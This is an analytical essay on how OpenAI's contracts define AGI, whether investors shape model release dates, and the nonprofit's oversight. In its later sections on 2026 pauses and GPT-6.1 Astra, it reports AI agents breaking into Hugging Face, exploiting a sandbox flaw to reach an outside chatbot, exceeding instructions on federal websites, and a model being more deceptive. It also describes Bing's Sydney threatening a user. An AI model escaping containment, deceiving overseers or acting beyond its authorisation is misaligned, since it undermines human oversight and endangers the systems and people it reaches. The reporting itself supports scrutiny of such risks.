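Drug companies often make large payments depend on a scientific result. For example, a big company licenses a small company's experimental drug and promises more money if the regulator approves it. Both companies can see whether the regulator has approved the drug, neither makes that decision, and both want an approved drug.

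An AGI trigger would need the same features. Both companies must be able to observe the event, and neither should be able to hasten or delay it easily. A neutral party must settle doubtful cases. The event also has to match what the companies care about, which is harder for AGI than for a drug because the two companies have different concerns. Microsoft wanted technology it could sell, while OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent any one company from controlling an unusually powerful technology.

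AGI has no regulator and, as the AGI Society notes, no generally accepted empirical test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares three well-known attempts to measure AGI and concludes that they are "not three estimates of one quantity". If that is right, better measurement won't make the definitions converge, and the parties to a contract have to choose one.

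### Work, profit and growth

The 2019 contract used the Charter's definition of AGI, which depends on whether AI outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". This is close to what both companies cared about, since a system that could do most paid work would be lucrative and powerful. But the parties could not easily observe whether a system met the definition. If AI outperforms people in 45 of 100 equally common occupations, and those 45 pay 55% of all wages, AGI has arrived if "most" is measured by wages but not if it is measured by jobs. The contract would also have to specify whether plumbing counts, and whether a system outperforms a person if it does slightly worse work at a hundredth of the price.

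Aguilera Briones rates economic definitions of AGI as only partly adequate on all five of his technical criteria, which include whether anyone could test the definition and whether it stays stable over time. He notes that OpenAI wrote the economic definition in its Charter and can revise it internally. He did all the scoring himself and concedes that nobody has checked whether others would reach the same ratings.

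A profit test, such as the reported $100 billion one, is much easier to check because accountants can audit profits, but it is also easy to manipulate. OpenAI could reach the figure sooner by cutting research, and Microsoft, which sells OpenAI computing power, could delay it by charging more. Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rejects the test because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also generate billions. The test could also miss AGI if three labs built it in the same year, since competition might leave none of them with much profit.

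Nadella proposed an economic benchmark in February 2025, in Patel's interview *Satya Nadella*. He dismissed "self-claiming some AGI milestone" as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%." Patel put the world economy at roughly $100 trillion, so growth of 10% would add about $10 trillion of output a year. In the same answer, Nadella mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for developed countries, so a contract using his benchmark would have to specify which figure applied.

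Growth is a fairly neutral test, because government statisticians measure it and neither company can do much to change it. But it reflects far more than AI. The American economy grew by about 6% in 2021 while recovering from the pandemic, which would have passed the 5% version. Under the 10% version, a lab could build a system that matched every human expert and still wait years to pass, while businesses reorganised and regulators caught up. Growth is a sensible measure for Nadella's purpose, which was to judge whether AI was delivering anything.

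### DeepMind's levels

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a graded scale in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They separate how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it covers, and compare it with adults who have the relevant skill. For translation, that would mean translators. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds:

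- A "Competent" AGI matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks.
- An "Expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile.
- A "Virtuoso" AGI reaches the 99th percentile.
- A "Superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone.

The level below these is "Emerging" AGI, where Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT in 2023. Systems from around 2024 were still at that level. Todd wrote in *Do we already have AGI?* in spring 2026 that even the framework's 2025 update had not moved the best systems to "Competent".

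A contract that defined AGI by percentiles would still need someone to choose the tasks and recruit the skilled adults. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, says that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that the scale has five grades of performance but treats breadth as either "narrow" or "general". They proposed five grades of breadth too. A contract that used both scales would need to specify a point on each.

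### Psychometric scores

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult, both in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each of them. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. It gives them ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. In October 2025 they published these scores:

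| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Of the five definitions, this one would be the most useful in a contract, because it names the abilities in advance and provides example tasks for each. But the total score depends heavily on how the abilities are weighted. GPT-5 would get 68% if knowledge, writing and mathematics together counted for half the score and the other seven abilities shared the rest equally, but 48% if the three kinds of memory counted for half. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable. They also warn that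 a system could score 90% while being unable to store any new memories.

A contract could avoid the argument over weights by requiring 100%, since a system with full marks on every task scores 100% under any weighting. But then a single weak skill could delay the whole transfer of rights. One of the speed tasks is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds, and it seems odd for a licence worth tens of billions of dollars to depend on that.

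The grading is also informal. Hendrycks and colleagues intend for people to run their own tests, publish their estimates and judge whether each other's are reasonable. That works well in a public debate, but companies in a dispute need one official grader. They would need new questions too, because a lab can raise its score by training on material similar to the test.

### OpenAI's "five levels"

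Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shown staff its own five-level scale of progress: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and, at the top, AI that could do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI researchers also wrote a paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which the company didn't publish.

Wired reported in June 2025 that the paper had complicated OpenAI's talks with Microsoft. The paper described a range of increasing capabilities and did not commit OpenAI to one definition of AGI. At the time, OpenAI's board could still declare AGI on its own authority, and the Charter's vague wording gave it wide discretion. If OpenAI published a detailed scale and placed its current models near the bottom, Microsoft could cite the paper to dispute any declaration made soon afterwards. OpenAI told Wired that the paper was an early attempt at classifying stages and not a scientific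 research paper.

This may well have been true, and researchers shelve drafts for many reasons. But a lab whose rights depend on a vague term has a financial motive not to clarify it, even if its own scientists want to.

### What the evidence of late 2026 would decide

By late 2026, AI systems were far more capable than the original examples in any of these definitions. The evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In November 2026, METR estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

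A contract that uses a time horizon would need to specify the reliability as well. Huxiu gives Astra's horizon as 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%, roughly a tenfold difference. At METR's current doubling rate, a tenfold gain takes about a year. Two companies that agreed on a horizon but didn't specify the reliability could therefore disagree by about a year on when a model had reached it.

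Scores on ARC-AGI-3 can also depend heavily on the test setup. The benchmark puts a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, and the model has to work out the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%.

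The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The published figures also changed. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, gave the standard score as 66% in a post, and Fortune found that five numbers in OpenAI's launch post had changed after publication. None of this is sinister, but a contract would have to specify the test setup and which published record counted. In November a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one.

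The year's mathematical results are harder to fit into the definitions. In September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model produced the proof, and that Astra then formalised and checked it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis published on LessWrong in December, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. Yet these results would not raise a psychometric score, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025. The Navier–Stokes work also involved two systems, and the AGI Society warns against crediting one model with what several achieved together. The 2019 contract referred to "a" system, so the parties could also have disputed whether systems working together qualified.

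The financial evidence is clearer. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. Even if it earned a 20% profit on that revenue, it would need ten years to accumulate $100 billion. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter, partly because companies were spending so much on AI infrastructure, which counts towards growth even before the AI is used.

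On these facts the definitions come out as follows:

| Test | Result in late 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better than humans at most economically valuable work | Cannot be decided as written, probably not met | Nobody has specified the jobs, the quality or the price |
| $100 billion in profits already earned | Not met | OpenAI is losing money |
| The ability to earn $100 billion | Cannot be decided | The answer is a forecast |
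| World growth of 10% | Not met | Even American growth is less than half of that |
| DeepMind's "Emerging" level | Met | Systems were already there in 2023 |
| DeepMind's "Competent" level | Cannot be decided | No agreed set of tasks and skilled adults |
| A psychometric score of 100% | Almost certainly not met | Models still don't retain what they learn |

The argument that AI has not met the work-based test is that it isn't reliable or independent enough. Huxiu describes an AI that ran a San Francisco shop by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, though a low score on a hard test doesn't show that a typical employee would do better. In the spring, Todd thought the work-based test was "clearly not reached",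 but he read it as requiring that an employer would prefer an AI for almost any job, which is stricter than "most". Models have also improved a lot since then.

I would put more weight on memory.

 

The consultancy Forrester found in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Astra wrote its own software tools while playing ARC-AGI-3, but that "the learning dies with the run". GPT-5 lost ten points for a similar gap in long-term storage.

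Forrester nevertheless declared that AGI had arrived, because Astra met criteria Forrester had published in August 2025. The first stage in those criteria, also called "competent", only requires a system to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. DeepMind's "Competent" level requires the median skill of trained adults across most tasks. A contract that said "competent AGI" without naming a source for the term could therefore have been triggered in September under Forrester's definition but not under DeepMind's.

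### Who would want an early declaration

OpenAI generally gained from an early declaration of AGI under the old clause, and Microsoft from a late one. Their arguments would have depended on the definition. On the work-based test, OpenAI could have measured work by wages and focused on desk jobs, while Microsoft could have insisted on counting every worker, including electricians and nurses.

Under the profit test, OpenAI would have wanted optimistic forecasts, which it also needs when it raises money. Microsoft would have had to dispute those forecasts as a licensee, even though it benefits as a shareholder when people believe them.

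Nadella's growth benchmark would have suited Microsoft. When he proposed it, Microsoft's licence was still due to end at AGI, and a licence that lasted until the world economy grew by 10% a year might never have ended. This doesn't make him wrong about growth, but OpenAI would have been foolish to accept his benchmark as the contract's test for AGI.

Researchers at Google, which competes with both OpenAI and Microsoft, wrote DeepMind's levels. If the contract followed later versions of the scale, those researchers could change the point at which Microsoft lost its rights. If the contract used psychometric scores instead, OpenAI could train its models on similar tests, and Microsoft could demand full marks on every task.

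Outsiders have interests as well. Nvidia sells more chips if customers believe that AGI has arrived, and Forrester sells advice on what to do about it. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI claims, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus had helped write the psychometric definition, but here he cited a different test, drawn up with Miles Brundage, which requires an AI to complete at least eight of ten tasks. Forrester accused him of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence. Marcus can reasonably use more than one test in an argument, but the parties to a contract have to settle on a test before they see the results.

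Defenders of fixed licence terms could argue that the companies would discuss AGI more honestly once no money depended on it. Brockman's remark only partly supports this. He could say what he personally believed, but without a contract to satisfy, he had no reason to define AGI.

### Amazon's conditional $35 billion

In February 2026, while Microsoft's AGI clause was still in force, Amazon was reportedly negotiating one of its own. Amazon would invest $15 billion in OpenAI upfront and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock market listing, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026), citing The Information.

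Amazon's filings confirmed the structure of the deal but only one of the conditions. According to GeekWire, Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, and would have to buy them after either of two events. One was a listing, and the other was a "Mandatory Funding Event", after which Amazon would have five business days to pay. The filings redacted the definition of that event. The commitment would expire at the end of 2028.

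Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." This leaves open whether the hidden event was AGI, because he ruled out only deals that stop at AGI, and the reported condition would have started a payment then. GeekWire took his answer as a sign that the event wasn't AGI.

A trigger of this kind would have created quite different incentives from Microsoft's. OpenAI would still have had a reason to declare AGI early, because doing so would have brought it $35 billion. But Amazon would have had less reason to resist a real breakthrough, since it would be buying shares at a price fixed beforehand, and real AGI would presumably make them worth more. The two companies would mainly have disagreed over a milestone that OpenAI had technically reached but that hadn't impressed investors.

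By 31 July Amazon had paid its full $50 billion investment in OpenAI, in instalments of $15 billion, $13.7 billion and $21.3 billion, according to the Chinese outlet TMTPost (2026). Lee (2026), in *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion*, also describes the investment as fully funded, though originally conditional. Zhang Yaqi (2026), in *Amazon Completes Its $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI had neither listed its shares nor achieved the required technical breakthrough. Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI and Microsoft had renegotiated their contract in April, which allowed Amazon's cloud business to provide services to OpenAI. Before the renegotiation, Microsoft had reportedly considered legal action over the Amazon partnership.

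So the condition was not met, and nothing public shows that the companies formally removed it. Amazon apparently used its right to buy early. Whether the blacked-out event was AGI remains unknown, but the timing was fortunate for Amazon, because five weeks later OpenAI might have argued that Astra was the breakthrough.

### Dates, stages, compute limits and panels

OpenAI and Microsoft dealt with the problem of defining AGI by using fixed dates, which leave nothing to adjudicate but are unrelated to what the technology can do. Microsoft can use AGI for five years if it arrives in 2027, but has no right to use it if it arrives in 2033.

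Staged thresholds reduce the stakes of each decision. If a licence worth $50 billion ends all at once, both companies have a reason to spend heavily on a dispute over that one event. If a fifth of the rights lapse at each of five stages, each dispute puts $10 billion at stake, though there could be five of them. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) shows what numerical stages could look like. To count as "self-improving", for example, a system must keep getting better for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain, with a record of changes that an auditor can check. The evaluator publishes some of the thresholds before the audit period begins. The thresholds can also become stricter over time, which a contract would have to forbid unless both sides agreed.

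Limits on computing power, like the ones Microsoft accepted in October 2025, are easier to verify than intelligence, especially for a partner that owns the machines. But the computing power that goes into a model is only loosely related to what the model can do. Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same trained model, so a limit on training would not have distinguished between them. One run scored 99.9% and cost about $19,000, while the other scored 62.7% and cost $26,000. A limit on training might still work as a temporary restriction if the parties revised it often enough to keep up with more efficient methods.

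A panel provides a neutral judge but no definition of AGI. Aguilera Briones suggests asking who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can appeal, and who may change the rules. The public terms of the October deal cover only certification, and only in outline. A better version would have appointed the experts in advance, let either company call on them, and given them a deadline and a written test.

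The written test would probably work better if it didn't mention AGI. Altman and Pachocki have said they want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that they intend to define what that means when they get there. Todd lists narrower milestones, including AI that can automate AI research. He suggests making this more precise by asking whether progress would slow down more if a lab stopped using its AI than if it fired its human researchers. But no lab will run that experiment, so outsiders would depend on the lab's own estimate.

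Specific dangerous abilities may be the most promising trigger for serving the original clause's public-interest purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI able to create a pandemic pathogen, attack critical infrastructure or conduct AI research without people could arrive before or after AGI. A contract could let a lab withhold from its commercial partner any model that has one of these abilities, and an outside panel could check the tests. The companies could still dispute the results, and the lab might exaggerate a danger to keep a valuable model to itself. But deciding whether a model can carry out a particular kind of attack is much easier than deciding whether it is generally intelligent.

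## Whether investors have changed when models are released

Nobody ever had to apply the AGI clause, but labs decide several times a year whether a model is ready for the public, so release decisions are better evidence of how investors' money affects a lab. They are also easy to misread, because outsiders can't tell from a hurried release alone who pushed for it.

### Investors, rivals and ambition

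A lab may rush a model because its investors want growth, because a rival is about to launch a similar one, or because its own leaders want to be first. These cases look much the same from outside, since in each the tests were short and someone on the safety staff was unhappy. The causes also reinforce each other, because investors worry about rivals and a lab with expensive ambitions needs investors. For each release, it therefore helps to ask whether the lab would still have moved the date if its investors hadn't cared about it.

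The best evidence of investor pressure would be a message or testimony in which an investor asks for a release date, or a contract that ties funding to a launch. If competition is the cause, release dates should move when a rival's plans become known, and even well-funded labs should rush. The clearest evidence of ambition would be a lab that rushed with no rival close behind and no investors expecting a return. OpenAI partly fit this description in 2017. It had no investors, and Sutskever was already asking for eight times as many GPUs, but the lab was worried about Google's DeepMind.

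The timing of a release is weak evidence that an investor influenced it. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, took Microsoft's first $1 billion in July, and published the full model in November. But Microsoft gained no obvious advantage from the release, because OpenAI gave the model away. OpenAI's stated reason for publishing it was that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse of the smaller versions it had released in the meantime.

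### Anthropic holds back Claude

Anthropic already had investors when it kept the first version of Claude for safety research in 2022. That April it announced a $580 million funding round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Investor pressure therefore seems to have played no part in Anthropic's decision to wait, but this case doesn't show how the company would respond to a less patient investor. Bankman-Fried also funded AI safety research and was unusually patient. His exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and by early 2023 Anthropic had taken money from Google.

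Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. By then its backers included a large technology company, so some pressure from investors is plausible. But Anthropic's stated policy was to wait until public models had nearly caught up. Because ChatGPT had been out for more than three months, that policy would have led to much the same date even without investor pressure.

### ChatGPT and the uninformed board

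Rumours about Claude seem to have hurried the release of ChatGPT. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's staff had heard a year earlier that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and that executives then gave employees a few weeks to add a chat interface to an existing model. If so, rumours of Anthropic's unreleased model helped prompt the kind of release that Anthropic had been trying not to provoke.

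OpenAI's management launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without telling the nonprofit's board. Helen Toner, a director at the time, testified in 2026 that she found out from screenshots on Twitter, according to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge. Toner wasn't surprised, because "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said in a deposition quoted by the Daily Journal. Shivon Zilis, another former director, criticised the launch, Particle News reports.

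A third director, Tasha McCauley, explained that the board's role was to oversee the company beneath it, which it did mainly by relying on what management told it. She said the directors were not confident that this information allowed them to decide "in an informed way", according to TechCrunch's account of the trial, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

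This testimony is weak evidence that investors set the date, though Musk's side used it to argue that OpenAI had abandoned its mission for money. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had given Microsoft, its largest investor, a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT, and that people at Microsoft disliked the timing because they were preparing their own chatbot and feared that OpenAI would upstage it. Microsoft apparently heard about the launch before the nonprofit's directors did, and would have preferred a later date.

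OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to be a commercial success either. According to The Atlantic, the highest guess in an office betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week, and ChatGPT passed 100 million within about two months. Investor pressure looks absent here, although management was negotiating a much larger investment from Microsoft that autumn and everyone must have had money in mind. Fear of a rival is a much better explanation for the timing of the release.

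### Bing's "Sydney" and the test in India

In the clearest case of an investor speeding up a release, the investor released the model itself.

Microsoft had been developing a chatbot for its Bing search engine, code-named Sydney, since at least late 2020 and had tried early versions on users in India. In the winter of 2022 it began testing a version that used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Microsoft went ahead without approval from the safety board the two companies had set up to review such releases. Nobody had told OpenAI's directors, who reportedly learned of the test from an employee as they left a long board meeting. The episode contributed to their decision to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

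During the testing period, in November 2022, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot, Sydney, was misbehaving. The user posted what appeared to be its replies, including "No one will listen to you or believe you."

Microsoft launched the new Bing anyway on 7 February 2023, as a limited preview with a waiting list. Within days the chatbot had generated threats against a student who had published its hidden instructions, and declarations of love to a New York Times reporter. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. It later raised the limit to 30.

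By the time OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name on 14 March 2023, some of the public had been using the model through Bing for five weeks. The Wall Street Journal reported that June that OpenAI had warned Microsoft the chatbot needed more work, and that Microsoft didn't wait. In this case, the evidence shows that an investor changed when a model reached the public, against the lab's advice. Microsoft could do this without a board vote or a threat to stop funding OpenAI because it had a licence to use the technology in its own products.

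Microsoft hurried mostly because of its rivalry with Google. Nadella said at the time of the launch that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Microsoft's licence let it go ahead despite OpenAI's caution. The damage was mainly embarrassment, but the same thing could happen again with a more dangerous model. Microsoft's present licence runs through 2032, and it is unclear from the published terms whether OpenAI must hand over a model that it considers unready.

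### A disputed review and a short one

In another case from the trial, OpenAI may have been trying to avoid a safety review. Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had not told her the truth about whether a new model had to go before the deployment safety board. Earlier press reports had identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. But she supported Altman's return that month because, Particle News reports, she thought the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

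It is hard to say how much skipping a review would have reduced safety. Lopatto quotes Toner's opinion that building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test whether a model is safe. Toner also thought the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Even a slapdash review may catch a problem, and it gives somebody outside the product team a chance to object.

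Investor pressure is plausible in this case because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares to outside investors that autumn, and an impressive new model would have helped the price. But Murati's complaint was about Altman's honesty, and he could have wanted to skip a review out of impatience. McCauley described broader doubts about whether the nonprofit was meaningfully overseeing the company at a time when, as Piedmont Exedra quotes her, "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher".

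OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported in July that the safety team had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and that the company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the paper. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

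Google's conference was probably one reason OpenAI chose that date in May. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that OpenAI's executives had wanted to launch before it. Investor pressure is a plausible second reason, since OpenAI raised money that October and a popular new product would have helped. But even if investors had been indifferent, OpenAI would probably still have launched the day before Google's event, and the safety team would have had the same week for testing.

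### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI repeatedly slowed down in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each halted job to decide which could safely resume.

A second problem was Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing for release. On 7 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI was slowing the model down because it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. eWeek went further than OpenAI in its headline, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI had said only that Astra might reach the threshold.

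On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. It said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the burden is permanent, because monitoring the models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, although OpenAI says the figure varies a lot by type of work.

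OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the warning. The delay probably lasted weeks, but its length is hard to judge because the August statement gives no earlier launch date.

The next pause began on 20 September. During a training task that involved searching, an agent found a flaw in how its environment looked up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI Publishes Three-Stage Safety Measures for AI in Development* (2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

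According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, OpenAI announced this pause hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI later said the pause had begun five days before the announcement. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and said it expected to pause again.

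It is unclear whether OpenAI did this against its investors' wishes. Its August statement mentions no objection from Microsoft, SoftBank or anyone else, but this is weak evidence that there was none, since a company would be unlikely to publish one. The drawback OpenAI has complained about is losing ground to rivals. Siddiqui reports that Altman raised the idea of a coordinated pause at a staff meeting, apparently also with rivals in mind.

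A pause in training is also a fairly mild test of investors' patience, because customers keep using existing models and the pause doesn't affect revenue until months later, when the next model is late. Withholding a model that is nearly ready for sale reduces revenue sooner.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. Reuters reported that the company had planned to release it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the story, said that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

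The persistence that Jain cited is much of what customers want from an agent that works unattended, and businesses might well have paid more for it. But it also makes an agent more likely to look for ways around restrictions, so OpenAI declined to sell an improvement that it had reason to think customers would like.

The decision to delay the release came from inside OpenAI. The Associated Press attributes the delay to concerns that the company's own researchers raised. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Executives can accept or reject its advice, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the nonprofit's board oversees their decisions. The delay was short, and OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

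If any investor pressed OpenAI to release GPT-6.1 in October, they did not succeed. The delay is the best evidence that OpenAI's safety staff can hold back a product, and it is also evidence against the claim that investors always get the release date they want.

However, a cautious investor could also have asked for the delay, so it doesn't show that OpenAI put its mission ahead of its investors' interests. OpenAI was under unusual public scrutiny and announced the delay one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Releasing a model that week with a known tendency to exceed its authority would have been bad for business. A company planning a stock market listing also has a further reason to avoid another break-in.

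In February 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day after an advertisement for its new chatbot, Bard, contained a factual error. It is unclear what lesson managers drew from this. Shareholders may have been punishing a mistake made in haste, or they may have concluded that Google was falling behind Microsoft, which would have been a reason to release models faster.

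A better test of whether investors affect release dates would be a model that was safe enough to avoid embarrassment, unsafe enough to worry the researchers, and well ahead of anything a rival was selling. GPT-6.1 doesn't seem to have met all three conditions.

### Release reviews since November

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out new rules for moving a model from training to the public. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. A model now passes through three stages, with a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move.

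During research, an OpenAI model works in an environment cut off from the internet. If the model passes its first review, staff can use it for real work, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that OpenAI regards this step as a major change in risk. Before this step, the company tests whether the model tries to get round safety restrictions and whether people can effectively monitor it. OpenAI also replays records of earlier internal coding work to see how the new model would have behaved.

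At the last stage, public release, OpenAI runs more tests, publishes the results, and reviews the alerts that the model set off while staff were using it. Outside testers examine the most capable models. If the evidence isn't good enough at any stage, OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold the release.

These rules would have affected several of the earlier cases. A safety team with one week, as with GPT-4o, could not do all of this properly. Because the rules require a review of every model, an executive would find it harder to say that a model didn't need one, as Murati says Altman did. The process also leaves records, so a future court might learn who wanted to shorten a review and why. It took a lawsuit and several hostile witnesses to establish this even roughly for 2022 and 2023.

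Investors could still influence releases under OpenAI's rules, most likely through the executives who meet them. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but those executives make the decision. OpenAI also wrote the rules and can loosen them. If it shortened the staff-use stage in the months before its listing, without better tests to justify the change, that would be fairly good evidence of investor pressure.

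### What a month's delay costs

Delaying a model costs OpenAI only the extra revenue that the model would have brought in, because customers keep paying for the existing models. People sometimes overstate this cost by counting all of OpenAI's revenue during the delay, which is about $4.2 billion a month, or $50 billion a year.

That share is a guess, and it makes a large difference. The last column uses the reported 20% revenue share.

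| Revenue the new model would add | OpenAI's loss from a month's delay | Microsoft's part of that loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $83 million | $17 million |
| 10% | $417 million | $83 million |
| 25% | $1.04 billion | $208 million |
| 50% | $2.08 billion | $417 million |

A minor update probably belongs in the first or second row. GPT-6.1 updated a model less than a month old, and OpenAI released its successor about a month after the planned date. If my guess of 2–10% is right, that delay cost between $83 million and $417 million.

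Even the higher figure, $417 million, is only about 6% of the roughly $7 billion a month that OpenAI was spending, judging by its third-quarter results. The true loss is smaller, because OpenAI saves the cost of running the new model for those customers.

A delay costs a lab less than the table indicates if the lab is short of computing power, because it can't earn much from a model that attracts more customers when it has no machines to serve them. OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it turned away subscribers.

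Pausing training can cost more than releasing an update late. If a quarter of OpenAI's monthly spending went on work that a pause stopped, and the staff and machines involved did nothing useful, the company would have wasted about $640 million in the 11 days from 20 September to 1 October. In practice, some of those staff and machines presumably did other work.

A delay also costs more if it pushes back later releases. If OpenAI releases four models in a year, each adding 10% of today's revenue, and all four come out a month late, it loses four times $417 million, or about $1.7 billion.

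Rivals can make a delay much more expensive. If customers who provide 1% of OpenAI's revenue leave for a competitor during a one-month delay and stay away for a year, OpenAI loses $500 million, which is more than the direct cost of delaying a model that adds 10% to revenue. If the customers who leave provide 5% of revenue, it loses $2.5 billion.

The month's $417 million matters little to investors because it is only 0.05% of OpenAI's May valuation of $852 billion. That valuation is about 17 times the company's annual revenue in November. If a delay convinced investors that OpenAI's revenue would be 2% lower from then on, and they kept valuing the company at the same multiple, it would be worth $17 billion less. Investors have little reason to object to a delay of a few weeks unless they think rivals are pulling ahead, which is also when the lab's own leaders would be most anxious to release.

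Microsoft has even less reason to object to a short delay if it considers only its revenue share. Its $83 million in the second row is about 0.3% of what it booked from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. If OpenAI is going to reach the cap on its payments anyway, Microsoft only gets that money later. It could lose more on its own products if customers are waiting for a model that a competitor already offers.

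A stock market listing would make short delays more awkward for OpenAI, because it would have to report its results every quarter. Delaying a model's release from late September to early October could turn a good quarter into a disappointing one, even if it barely changed the results for the year.

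## Whether OpenAI's nonprofit can enforce its mission

OpenAI wrote its own release rules and can loosen them unless someone stops it. Since 2019, stopping it has been the job of its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, whose board has the legal power to overrule managers and investors. The board fully used that power once, when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, but it had to reinstate him within five days. Two state attorneys general have since set out narrower powers for the nonprofit in writing, but as far as is publicly known, it has not yet used them against serious resistance.

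### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's investors had no vote on who ran the company in 2023. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, controlled the capped-profit company, and could dismiss its chief executive by simple majority. Three directors had left that year without being replaced, so the board had shrunk from nine members to six and four votes made a majority.

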